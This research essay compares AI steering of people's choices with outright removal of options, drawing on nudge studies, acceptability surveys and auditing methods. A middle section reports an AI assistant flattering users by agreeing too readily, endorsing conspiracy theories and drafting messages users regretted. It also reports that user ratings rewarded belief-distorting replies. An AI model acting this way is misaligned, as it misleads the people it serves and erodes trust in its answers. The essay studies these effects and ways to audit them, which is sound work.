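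### When people think an AI has predicted their choice

An AI system can also steer people without recommending anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice and that B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take B alone. Their choice could not change what was already in the boxes.

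| | The AI predicted "only B" | The AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both | $4 | $1 |

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. Taking both boxes pays a dollar more in each column, so a person who uses causal reasoning, which considers only what their action can cause, will take both. In evidential reasoning, a person treats their choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is nearly always right, people who take only B usually get $3 and people who take both usually get $1, so taking only B looks better. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of reasoning is correct.

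No algorithm was predicting anything, but in the first experiment, 41% of people took only B when they believed that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined what was in the box. In a larger experiment, the figures were 42 to 45% with the AI and 15.3% with a random process. Exchanging messages with a real chatbot beforehand made no difference.

Naito and Shirado report that taking only B reduced people's earnings by 10.7 to 42.9%. About 42.9% of people in the AI conditions gave up a dollar this way, which is a 42.9% loss if everyone could have had $1 and a 10.7% loss if everyone could have had $4. These figures compare people's earnings with what they would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes. But roughly 18% of people took only B even when the process was random, so the supposed prediction accounts for a little over half of the loss.

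Evidential reasoning may not explain the whole effect. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, whichever choice a person makes. Someone who treats their choice as evidence then expects:

only B: 3*p* dollars

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars

Taking only B is better if *p* is more than 2/3. People in the larger experiment thought, on average, that the AI was right about 62% of the time. At that rate, B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. People who took only B didn't give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Some of them may have thought the AI was more accurate than the average estimate, but others must have had different reasons. People who liked taking risks were more likely to choose only B, which makes sense because B might be empty.

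The influence persisted even when the predictions were repeatedly wrong. In another experiment, people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Fewer people took only B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the last round, about twice the share in the earlier experiment with a random process. As more people took both boxes, the fixed prediction was right more often, so an observer might have thought that the AI was improving.

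This is a different way for an option to be open without being much use. A patient who has never heard of waiting can't consider it, but the people in this experiment knew about both choices. Anyone who tried to take both boxes succeeded, so counting options or measuring success would show no loss. Yet some of them seem to have ruled out the top payoff of $4, which requires doing something the AI didn't expect. They may have felt they couldn't surprise it.

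Naito and Shirado interpret this as a narrowing of the futures people consider. They recorded people's choices, estimates and explanations, but not which possibilities came to mind. Asking people to list the possible outcomes before choosing would test this interpretation more directly.

Predictions from human experts can have the same effect. Naito and Shirado also described everyday situations with the same structure, including a job interview and a coupon for mobile data. People chose the equivalent of "only B" in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. A doctor who says "I expect you'll want surgery" might therefore influence a patient more than an AI assistant would, though an assistant can make a prediction for every patient who opens the booking page.

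### What happened to ordinary nudges

Research on nudges gives reason to expect some of these effects to shrink. *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies. The average effect, after a correction to the paper, was 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would choose something without a nudge, an effect of this size means about two thirds would choose it with one.

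Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied later that year in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. After adjusting for this, Maier and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would move the share from 50% to just under 52%. The average combines very different nudges, such as defaults and reminders, so some may work well even if the typical one does little.

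In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining every trial, published or not, from two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In a sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges, since the government teams rarely changed defaults.

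Sabour's experiment looks more like the academic trials, with few participants and a large effect, so a repetition might well find a smaller one. Selective publication is a smaller worry for the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had a huge sample and registered their plans in advance. But their participants were taking a paid survey, whereas a government letter or an AI assistant has to compete for attention with everything else in a person's day. Unlike a letter, though, an assistant can answer objections.

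### Signs of influence in real conversations

A different kind of evidence comes from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

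This definition of empowerment concerns how people use their options, which empowerment measured in bits leaves out. A prisoner with almost no options could be fully empowered under this definition by understanding the situation and acting on their own values.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't see people's values or later actions, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has potential for distorted beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms that someone is the victim of a plot, and for distorted value judgments if a person lets Claude decide whether their partner is "toxic". For actions, a typical case is sending a partner a message that Claude wrote in full. Another Claude model rated each conversation for all three kinds of potential. The table combines the ratings Anthropic published with the paper's figures for conversations that showed signs of actual distortion.

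| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

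An AI system can have the potential to harm people without harming them. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about them. A doctor could abuse this position, but most patients are better off for trusting their doctors. Similarly, someone may send Claude's draft of a message unchanged because it expresses exactly what they mean.

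The signs of actual distortion are closer to evidence of harm. Some people regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. These counts probably miss many cases, since people may never realise they were misled, or may not return to complain. But the analysis has no control group. Someone who believed in a plot before talking to Claude might have acted on the belief anyway, so we can't tell how much Claude affected what people did.

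The ratings also cover one conversation at a time, so they don't show whether the severe cases came from many people or from a few who returned every day. The check on the automatic ratings was lenient. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level is the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

In most cases, Claude was answering people who asked what to do or whether they were right, not pushing them toward anything. It most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing too readily. This kind of steering might not change how many people choose each option. Suppose 50 of 100 people are inclined to leave their partners and 50 to stay. An assistant that agrees with everyone would make all of them more certain, but 50 would still leave. It would harm those whose first inclination was wrong.

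Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated those with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. But ratings stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those people still believed them. A company that trained its assistant only on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people.

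Anthropic trains its assistants partly with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. When Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among replies to 360 artificial requests, the share of disempowering replies changed little. This is a better result than the raw ratings would suggest, but the model didn't do much to prevent such replies.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise followed the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and its cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. Users may have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the total. The trend doesn't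 show that each new model was worse than the last.

### Small shifts across a million people

None of these studies reliably measures how much an assistant in ordinary use changes people's choices. Suppose the effect is about as small as that of the average government nudge, or the corrected average for published nudges, and raises each person's chance of choosing A over B from 50% to 52%. Both options stay open, and at least 98 of every 100 people might choose as they would have anyway.

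If a million people choose independently, the expected number who choose A rises from 500,000 to 520,000. Chance alone makes the total vary with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

The shift is 40 times as large as this. In a vote, it would raise A's chance of winning from one in two to near certainty. Even a shift from 50% to 50.1% would add 1,000 votes, or two standard deviations, and give A about a 98% chance of winning.

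Weak steering can change the result of a vote only if the vote is close. If 55% of people were already going to choose A, A would have won without any influence. But when the number of people who choose each option matters, steering can have a large effect even if the split isn't close. In the treatment example, weak steering raised the share of patients choosing surgery from 50% to 52%. Among a million patients, that would lead to 20,000 more operations, with their risks and costs, even though no patient had lost an option.

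Real choices are seldom independent, because news, weather and advertising push many people the same way at once. A model can include this by letting a shared event raise or lower everyone's chance of choosing A by a random amount, in addition to the assistant's two points.

| Typical size of the shared swing | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Nearly 100% |
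| 0.5 percentage points | 5,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 percentage points | 20,000 | 84% |
| 5 percentage points | 50,000 | 66% |

The expected shift is still 20,000 in every row, but a larger swing makes that shift less likely to decide the result. A shared swing of five points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's choices. That is too small to notice by comparing two voters, but it makes the total vary 100 times as much as it would if people chose independently.

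The assistant itself can cause the correlation. Suppose everybody uses the same one, and each update makes it lean toward A or B by two percentage points, with equal chance. Averaged over many updates, it favours neither option, and each person still has a 50% chance of choosing A. But after any one update, the expected total for A is either 520,000 or 480,000, so the direction of the lean decides the vote unless something else also shifts many people's choices together. If people used many assistants that leaned in unrelated directions, most of the leans would cancel out.

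## Which form of influence do people accept?

In surveys about government policy, people usually prefer steering to restriction, and they prefer plain information to both. But few studies isolate the form of the influence, and approval also depends on what a policy is for, who is behind it and whom it affects.

### Surveys of nudges

The largest surveys ask about nudges without offering a ban for comparison. *Trusting Nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2018) surveyed about 5,500 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States. Respondents could only "approve" or "disapprove" of each of 15 hypothetical policies on health, safety and the environment. Most of the policies had majority support in most countries. Together with earlier rounds, the surveys cover 20,501 people in 16 countries. Support was highest in China and South Korea and noticeably lower in Denmark,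 Hungary and Japan.

These answers don't show that people prefer nudges to bans. Someone who approves of a nudge toward green energy may simply like green energy, and might also approve of a law requiring it. The list also mixes the two forms of influence. One of the 15 "nudges" is a meat-free day in public canteens, which removes an option for a day.

### The same aim by different means

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, separated people's views of a policy's method from their views of its aim. They asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States to compare ways a government could get people to eat less fatty food. One was a phone app with nutritional information about restaurant menus. The students chose between the app and an alternative several times, each time with a different figure for how well the alternative would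 work. A student who chose the app even when the alternative would work better was accepting a smaller benefit to public health to avoid the other method. The table shows how many students did so.

| Alternative to the app | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants list the healthiest dishes first | 37% | 35% | 21% |
| A tax on very fatty restaurant food | 51% | 63% | 41% |
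| No very fatty food in restaurants on Wednesdays | 84% | 73% | 66% |

In all three countries, the ban was the least popular alternative, even though it covered only one day a week. These figures leave out the 14 to 25% of students who thought the government shouldn't intervene at all. The tax counts as steering, like the reordered menu, but was much less popular. The strength of an influence therefore seems to matter as well as its form.

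Hidden steering may be nearly as unpopular as a ban. In another of their studies, students considered background music that would lead people in workplace cafeterias to eat more healthily without realising it. Between 55 and 67% would rather have green labels on healthy food, even if the labels worked less well. The comparison with the ban is loose, since labels may be more attractive than an app. Almost nobody objected to the aim. In Germany and Israel, the best predictor of disapproval was the belief that a government shouldn't influence people without their knowledge.

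Conly argued that banning something is no less respectful than manipulating people. Few of these students seem to have concluded that a ban is better. Those who disliked steering mostly wanted information instead.

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which more than 14,000 Americans made decisions with real consequences. They decided whether to intervene in a stranger's choice between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Each participant knew that the stranger had misjudged the odds and was about to gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if aware of the true odds. About 85% of those who could tell the stranger the true odds did so, compared with about a third of those who could help only by taking the gamble away.

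The second experiment suggests why. When participants had to assign the stranger one of the two payments, about 70% chose the $4. Bartling and colleagues estimate that half of this group (35% of all participants) would remove the gamble because the $4 was better for the stranger, while the other half (34%) agreed that the $4 was better but wouldn't take away the choice. Another 17.5% seem to have thought the gamble was better for the stranger, perhaps because it pays $5 on average. By these estimates, only about half of the people who refused to remove the gamble were protecting the stranger's freedom.

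Bartling and colleagues describe this as the first experiment on how the form of a paternalistic intervention affects people's willingness to use it. But it compares only removing options with providing information. A default or a frightening message would also have left the stranger free to choose, and might have been much less popular than information.

The broadest evidence comes from health policy. In *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours*, Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues (2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to policies on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise. Support was generally higher for less intrusive measures. For example, people consistently preferred warning labels and education to taxes. However, the review ranks policies by how intrusive they are, which isn't quite the same as comparing steering with removing options. Its middle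 category, "guiding choice", consists of taxes and other incentives, not nudges. Its most intrusive category, "restricting or eliminating choice", includes plain cigarette packaging, which leaves every brand on sale.

Its results also include exceptions to the ranking. People strongly supported smoking bans in workplaces and restaurants, while 17 of 21 studies found little support for using prices to reduce drinking. A ban can be more acceptable than a tax if the ban's aim is more popular.

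### Judging policies together or separately

People's answers also depend on whether they see an alternative. Davidai and Shafir (2018), in *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, compared nudges with traditional policies such as information campaigns. People strongly preferred the traditional policies when they judged both kinds side by side. When they judged each policy separately, this preference was much weaker and they saw the nudges as less paternalistic. Even in side-by-side comparisons, people were willing to endorse nudges if they knew how effective each policy was.

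Someone who reads only about a preselected box may not consider that it could have been left blank. The attempt to influence people is easier to see when the preselected screen is shown next to one with no preselection. Neither way of asking gives people's true opinion. Separate judgments probably predict better whether patients will complain, because a patient normally sees only one booking screen, but a hospital choosing between two screens has to compare them.

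People's dislike of removing options doesn't seem to depend on how a study measures it. Arad and Rubinstein's students compared policies side by side, whereas each participant in Bartling's first experiment could use only one kind of intervention. Both groups were much less willing to restrict choice than to inform people. How people rank nudges against information seems less stable, and Davidai and Shafir didn't test nudges against bans.

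### What else changes approval

The same form of influence can be popular or unpopular depending on who gains. The Marketing Society's *Go on, nudge me* describes an American survey in which 80% of people approved of automatic enrolment in a pension plan, but 73% disapproved of a default that would donate $50 of a person's tax refund to the Red Cross. People can refuse either default, but the pension money stays with the person who saves it, while someone who overlooks the donation loses $50. An assistant that preselects surgery might likewise be acceptable if it does so for the patient's health, but not to fill operating theatres.

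Trust in the influencer matters too. Sunstein and colleagues estimated that an otherwise average person had about a 55% chance of approving of a policy encouraging green energy if they had the lowest possible trust in public institutions, and almost a 95% chance if they had the highest. This is a correlation, so building trust wouldn't necessarily raise approval by as much. Arad and Rubinstein varied the influencer in their study of cafeteria music. When an employer was responsible instead of the government, the share of students with a negative view fell from 45% to 18% in Israel and from 31% to 14% in the United States. In Germany, it fell from 35% to 25%, though that drop could be due to chance.

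People usually accept influence more readily when they can see how it works. *Better off as judged by themselves* describes a study in which people assessed methods for changing their own behaviour, such as diet, smoking or spending. They found transparent methods more acceptable than opaque ones, though on average they accepted every method except an opaque one for personal finances. Explaining a policy can also make it more acceptable. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Providing fairness and effectiveness reasoning for obesity policies increases policy support* that people were more supportive of obesity policies when they heard why the policies were fair and would work.

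But openness can provoke resistance. In another study by Arad and Rubinstein, 74 to 79% of students said they would join a scheme that automatically saved 8% of their salary until they cancelled. When other students read that the government had made employers enrol everyone, only 42 to 55% of the Germans, 60 to 65% of the Americans and 68 to 70% of the Israelis said they would stay in. Some students apparently rejected a scheme they would otherwise have chosen, a reaction psychologists call *reactance*. But the decisions were hypothetical and leaving took no effort. With a real default, many people who disliked the government's involvement might never get round to cancelling.

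Reactance can affect people who weren't going to choose the missing option. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of consumer research, cites evidence that shoppers are less satisfied and more likely to switch stores when a product is out of stock, even if it wasn't their favourite. If patients react similarly, removing check-ups could annoy some of the 80% who would have chosen surgery or medication.

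People are more willing to restrict choice when doing so protects others, especially children. Diepeveen and colleagues found strong support for limiting sales of tobacco and alcohol to minors, and for tougher penalties for drink-driving. They also found that people support a policy more when they don't engage in the behaviour it targets. This support need not come from a wish to protect others, since a non-smoker may support a smoking ban just because it doesn't affect them.

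### When the influencer is an AI system

These studies covered governments, employers and individuals, so applying their findings to AI involves some guesswork. A government ban applies to everyone, but a user refused by one AI assistant may be able to try another. People might therefore mind a refusal less than a ban. They might mind the refusal more if the assistant is their only way to book treatment, or if they think a company should not be making the decision.

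Approval of a fixed policy may also not carry over to a system that adapts. In *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) imagine an electronic wallet that recommends investments. A user might agree to its nudges once, perhaps through a default setting, and later not know how to withdraw consent. Nallur and colleagues argue that people should be able to see and refuse such nudges without a penalty. This is an ethical proposal rather than evidence of what users accept, but it points to a problem for surveys, because someone who approved of the wallet's first nudges may know nothing about the ones it uses a year later.

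A survey about the clinic's assistant could vary the form of influence and its purpose separately. Some people would read that the assistant preselects surgery, and others that it no longer books check-ups. Half of each group would be told that the purpose was to improve patients' health, and the other half that it was to raise the hospital's income. If purpose affected approval more than form did, people's apparent preference for steering might partly reflect an assumption that nudges are well meant.

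### Approval and justification

A large majority can approve of an influence that treats some people unfairly. Suppose the clinic asks 100 patients whether it should stop offering check-ups. The 80 who don't want check-ups say yes, so the policy has 80% approval, but the 20 who would lose a treatment they want all oppose it.

People may also approve of an influence because they haven't noticed it. Most participants in the experiment with secretly manipulative assistants found them helpful, and Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seem to have left them with false beliefs. Others may know about an influence but think it works only on other people. About half of the students who didn't object to the cafeteria music still agreed with the concern about manipulation, but thought the benefits outweighed it.

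Disapproval isn't conclusive either. In the drone experiment, people who could select only one action made the best decisions but felt less autonomous. Diepeveen and colleagues found that support for smoking bans rose after governments introduced them, most of all among smokers. Some smokers may have discovered that they liked cleaner air or found it easier to cut down. Others may have got used to a rule they couldn't change, which is a weak defence of the ban because people can get used to bad rules too.

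Arad and Rubinstein argue that people care about how an outcome comes about, so resentment of a method counts against it even if the outcome is good. This is a reason to consider people's objections when judging a policy, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give them.

### Telling acceptance from silence

Complaints are a poor measure of acceptance because people complain only about what they notice. Suppose 100 patients use each version of the clinic's assistant. One version openly removes the option to wait, so 20 patients lose the treatment they wanted, and if half of them complain, the hospital receives ten complaints. Another version steers patients toward surgery and changes the treatment of at least 30, but if only two notice and one complains, the hospital receives one complaint. Judged by complaints, steering looks ten times as acceptable, even though it changed more patients'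 treatment.

Asking patients whether the assistant influenced them has a similar problem. Suppose ten of the 100 steered patients say it changed their choice. Since it changed at least 30 choices, at least 20 patients don't realise that it changed theirs. They may sincerely approve of the assistant without knowing how it affected them.

To test whether patients' acceptance is informed, the hospital could tell them before treatment what the assistant did, how much it shifts choices and who benefits, then let them choose again from a balanced presentation of the options. Some people would change their minds anyway, so a second group should choose again without the explanation. If 25% of the informed patients switched treatment and 5% of the others did, the explanation would account for about 20 of the 25 percentage points.

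Patients who kept their choice wouldn't necessarily approve of the steering. They might have kept it because they had already told their families about the operation, or because they had concluded that surgery was right for them despite how the assistant had promoted it. The hospital would also need to ask whether they wanted the assistant to work this way next time, and offer a usable alternative to those who said no. If patients can book only through the assistant, their continued use of it is weak evidence that they accept it.

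## Which form is easier to audit?

A hospital that wanted to know whether its booking assistant treated patients fairly would need different evidence for each form of influence. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, the economist Edward Glaeser (2006) argued that the public can monitor "hard" paternalism, such as taxes and bans, much more easily than "soft" paternalism, which relies on persuasion. Voters can see how large a tax is and which activities the law forbids, and they can set limits in advance. Persuasion requires officials to adapt their message to the situation and word it creatively, so it is hard to write a rule about how far they may go or to prove that a particular statement broke it. Glaeser therefore expected governments to abuse soft paternalism more. He added that smokers and drinkers resist taxes and bans, while people who have been persuaded come to support the effort that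 persuaded them.

Glaeser counts taxes as hard paternalism, although a tax leaves every option open, so his line between hard and soft paternalism doesn't exactly match the one between removal and steering. His argument is about whether outsiders can measure an influence, and some steering is easy to measure. Anyone can see a preselected box, for instance. He also had laws in mind, which governments publish, whereas an AI system can drop an option without telling anyone. The relevant comparison for AI is therefore between hidden removal and hidden steering.

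### How many observations each form takes

An auditor can find a complete block by trying the option once. If the assistant never books check-ups, the first tester who asks for one won't get it. One person's choice says almost nothing about steering, because a patient who chose surgery might have chosen it anyway. The auditor has to compare two groups, ideally by randomly giving some patients the assistant as it is and others an even presentation of the treatments. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

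*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the two groups that choose a treatment. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the groups don't differ. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size at 80%.

| Shift in the share choosing a treatment | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | About 70 |
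| 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |
| 20% to 19% | About 25,000 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a shift one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many people to detect. The strong steering in the running example would be easy to find, but a fall from 20% to 19% would not, even though it would change the treatment of 10,000 patients in a million. An outside auditor with 300 volunteers in each group could reliably detect only a fall of about eight percentage points. A company with 500,000 users in each group could detect a fall of about 0.2 points, so it can measure its own steering far more precisely than outsiders can.

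Partial blocks take more effort to find than complete ones. Suppose the assistant loses a random 1% of requests to wait. The chance that *n* test requests catch at least one loss is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an AI system loses 1% of patients' requests to wait, an auditor who checks about 300 requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was lost. An auditor who looked only at final treatments would need about 625,000 patients in each group to detect the same problem, because it lowers the share who wait only from 20% to 19.8%.

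The figure of 300 holds only if every failed request is a block. If ordinary faults also lose 2% of all requests, the auditor has to distinguish a 3% failure rate for requests to wait from a 2% rate for other requests, which takes about 3,800 requests of each kind. The figure also holds only if every attempt has the same chance of being blocked. If the assistant blocks everyone with a particular insurer, and 1% of patients have that insurer, a tester with a different insurer would never be blocked, however many times they tried. The auditor would need about 300 testers drawn at random from all patients, or one tester with the blocked insurer.

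### Why logs are not enough

Suppose the clinic's log shows that none of its last 1,000 patients chose to wait. The clinic may have removed the option, or the assistant may have steered patients so strongly that each had only a 0.1% chance of choosing it. In the second case, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that no one chose to wait. An auditor could use the log to rule out a probability above about 0.3% per patient, but not to tell whether the option was removed or just very unlikely to be chosen.

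A log that recorded requests as well as treatments would show when patients asked to wait and were refused. But if the screen has no button for waiting, patients can't enter that request, so the log won't contain it. An entry for one patient who waited would prove that the option was open, but only to that patient at that time.

Active testing can distinguish steering from removing an option because the tester chooses what to ask for. A tester told to insist on waiting will get a check-up if the assistant only steers, however persuasive it is, but not if the clinic has removed the option. It might take years to get the same evidence from real patients.

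*The Verification Tax* (2026) reaches a similar result for checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. By its formulas, the lowest error rate an auditor can meaningfully check falls only with the square root of the number of cases if the auditor waits for them to arrive, but in direct proportion to that number if the auditor chooses which cases to query. Detecting steering and blocks follows the same pattern. To find an effect a tenth as large, the auditor needs about 100 times as many patients for a shift in shares, but only ten times as many requests for a random block. The paper adds that no current evaluation framework supports active querying on a large scale.

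Testing also requires a system that still runs. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that a record of a decision cannot by itself show what the system would have decided in other circumstances. If the hospital updates the assistant in June and a patient complains in September about advice from May, the auditor needs the May version or the results of tests run on it at the time. If the auditor has neither, the paper recommends admitting that nobody can answer the question, and warns against silently substituting a newer model.

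### The option that nobody mentions

A booking form has a fixed menu, so an auditor can compare this month's options with last month's. This is harder with a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time. If it discusses surgery and medication but doesn't mention waiting, a third reasonable treatment, no error message or greyed-out button shows that an option is missing. Only an auditor who already knows that waiting is reasonable will notice the omission. This is the hardest case for the view that removal is easy to detect, because the omission works much like a block for a patient who has never heard of waiting.

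To detect missing options, an auditor needs a list of the options an answer should have included. Clinical guidelines might supply one for medical treatments, but no authority has a complete list of ways to deal with a difficult colleague. The auditor could collect suggestions from several assistants and some human advisers and check which ones each assistant leaves out, but this would miss any option that they all overlook. Someone must also decide which suggestions are good enough to count, since no answer can include everything.

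Given a list of the options, two kinds of tester can distinguish influences that look the same to an ordinary patient. One plays a patient who knows nothing and asks what the options are. The other plays a patient who already knows that waiting is an option and asks for it.

| What the assistant does | Uninformed tester | Informed tester |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the treatments evenly | Hears about waiting | Gets a check-up |
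| Steers by leaving out waiting | Doesn't hear about it | Gets a check-up |
| Removes waiting openly | Hears that it is unavailable | Is refused, with an explanation |
| Removes waiting silently | Doesn't hear about it | Gets no check-up |
| Offers waiting but loses every request | Hears about waiting | Gets no check-up |

An auditor who used only informed testers would find no problem with the second assistant, while one who used only uninformed testers couldn't tell omission from silent removal.

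Omissions can also vary from one conversation to the next, so an auditor can't rely on a single answer. If the assistant leaves out the option of waiting in 10% of answers to patients with one insurer and 30% of answers to patients with another, the auditor needs about 60 conversations of each kind to detect the difference. Software can run these conversations cheaply, but they show only what the assistant says. To find out how it affects people's choices, the auditor has to study real people.

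### What a recommender could show

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or news, are a middle case. Their catalogue is fixed, but each user sees only a small part of it. In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) proposed a way to audit what such a system could show someone. Like the penalties researchers use to train robots, their measure uses the idea of reachability, but it concerns what users can do rather than what the system can do.

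The recommender gives each item a score for each user and then picks one item partly at random:

chance of recommending item *i* = e^(β × score of *i*) / sum, over all items *j*, of e^(β × score of *j*)

The setting β (beta) controls how strongly the system favours high scores. If β is 0, every item is equally likely to be recommended, and if β is very large, the system nearly always picks the item with the highest score. The user can influence the scores by rating items. An item's *maximum reachability* is the highest chance of being recommended that the user could give it through any permitted set of ratings. The *lift* is this number divided by the item's chance of being recommended without any special effort, and it measures how much influence the user has.

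Suppose a health app recommends one of three articles, on surgery, medication and waiting. Their scores are 3, 2 and 0, and β is 1, so their chances of being recommended are about 70%, 26% and 4%. If the best possible ratings would change the scores to 2, 1 and 2, the article on waiting has a maximum reachability of 42% and a lift of 12. With β at 4, the same change gives a lift of more than 80,000, mainly because the original chance was below one in 100,000. Curmei and colleagues warn that a very high lift can simply reflect a tiny starting chance.

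The researchers tested the method on systems trained on public data, including a million film ratings from 6,040 people. In one test, users could strategically rate the ten films the system would have recommended next. They compared two kinds of recommender and asked whether films with higher average ratings were also more available, meaning more likely to be recommended to a typical user. The table shows the rank correlation between average rating and availability, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

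| Recommender | With no special effort | With the best possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, which learns hidden traits of users and films | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, which relies on similar films | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Both systems normally favoured highly rated films. With matrix factorisation, users could overcome much of this bias, so part of it would in practice come from how people use the system. With nearest neighbours, the bias remained whatever users did. The correlations behind these findings compare only the order of the films, so they don't show how much less available the lower-rated films were.

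Removing such limits doesn't have to make recommendations less accurate. Curmei and colleagues proved that designers of a matrix factorisation system can make every item reachable without changing any of its predictions. But the proof assumes that people can rate enough varied items and give ratings of any size, whereas real ratings are usually capped at five stars.

An auditor can learn more from low reachability than from high reachability. If no ratings from a user could give a film more than a negligible chance of being recommended, the recommender has effectively removed it from that user's suggestions, though the user may still find it by searching. High reachability doesn't show that anyone is likely to see the film, because the measure assumes that users know exactly how the model works and rate items solely to get the film recommended. A system could pass the audit while steering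 nearly everyone toward the same ten films. Curmei and colleagues therefore call reachability a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and say that the results may not reflect users' likely experience.

The audit also needs a detailed model of how ratings change the scores. Curmei and colleagues' efficient method works when each score changes in proportion to the ratings, which is true of some common recommenders. It doesn't apply to a chatbot, where a user can type anything.

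### People whom no permitted action can help

An option can be open to most people but closed to a few. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) look for these few among people whom a computer model has denied something, such as a loan. Their method, *recourse verification*, checks whether a person could get a different decision by changing something about their application.

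The auditor first writes down which changes are possible. A person can open another bank account but can't become younger, and someone who spends two more years with a bank also becomes two years older. Software uses these rules to work out the *reachable set*, every version of the application the person could bring about. It then runs the model on each version. If the model approves any of them, the answer is "yes", and if it rejects them all, the answer is "no". If the software has checked only part of the set and found no approval, it gives no answer.

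Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 invented applicants and a model that knows only two things about them.

| Applied before? | Aged 60 or over? | Would repay | Wouldn't repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The model approves 108 of the 150 applicants. The 42 in the last row can do nothing to get a loan, because nobody can undo an earlier application or become younger, although 15 of them would repay it. No rule based on earlier applications and age makes fewer mistakes. The model is right for 68% of applicants, while approving everybody would be right for 60%. A log would show a 72% approval rate, which makes a loan look like an option that is usually available.

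The researchers then tested three kinds of model on real credit data. The table shows the percentage of refused applicants who had no way to get approval.

| Data | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, the boosted trees and the random forest predicted about equally well, so a lender could have removed options for fewer people by choosing the boosted trees.

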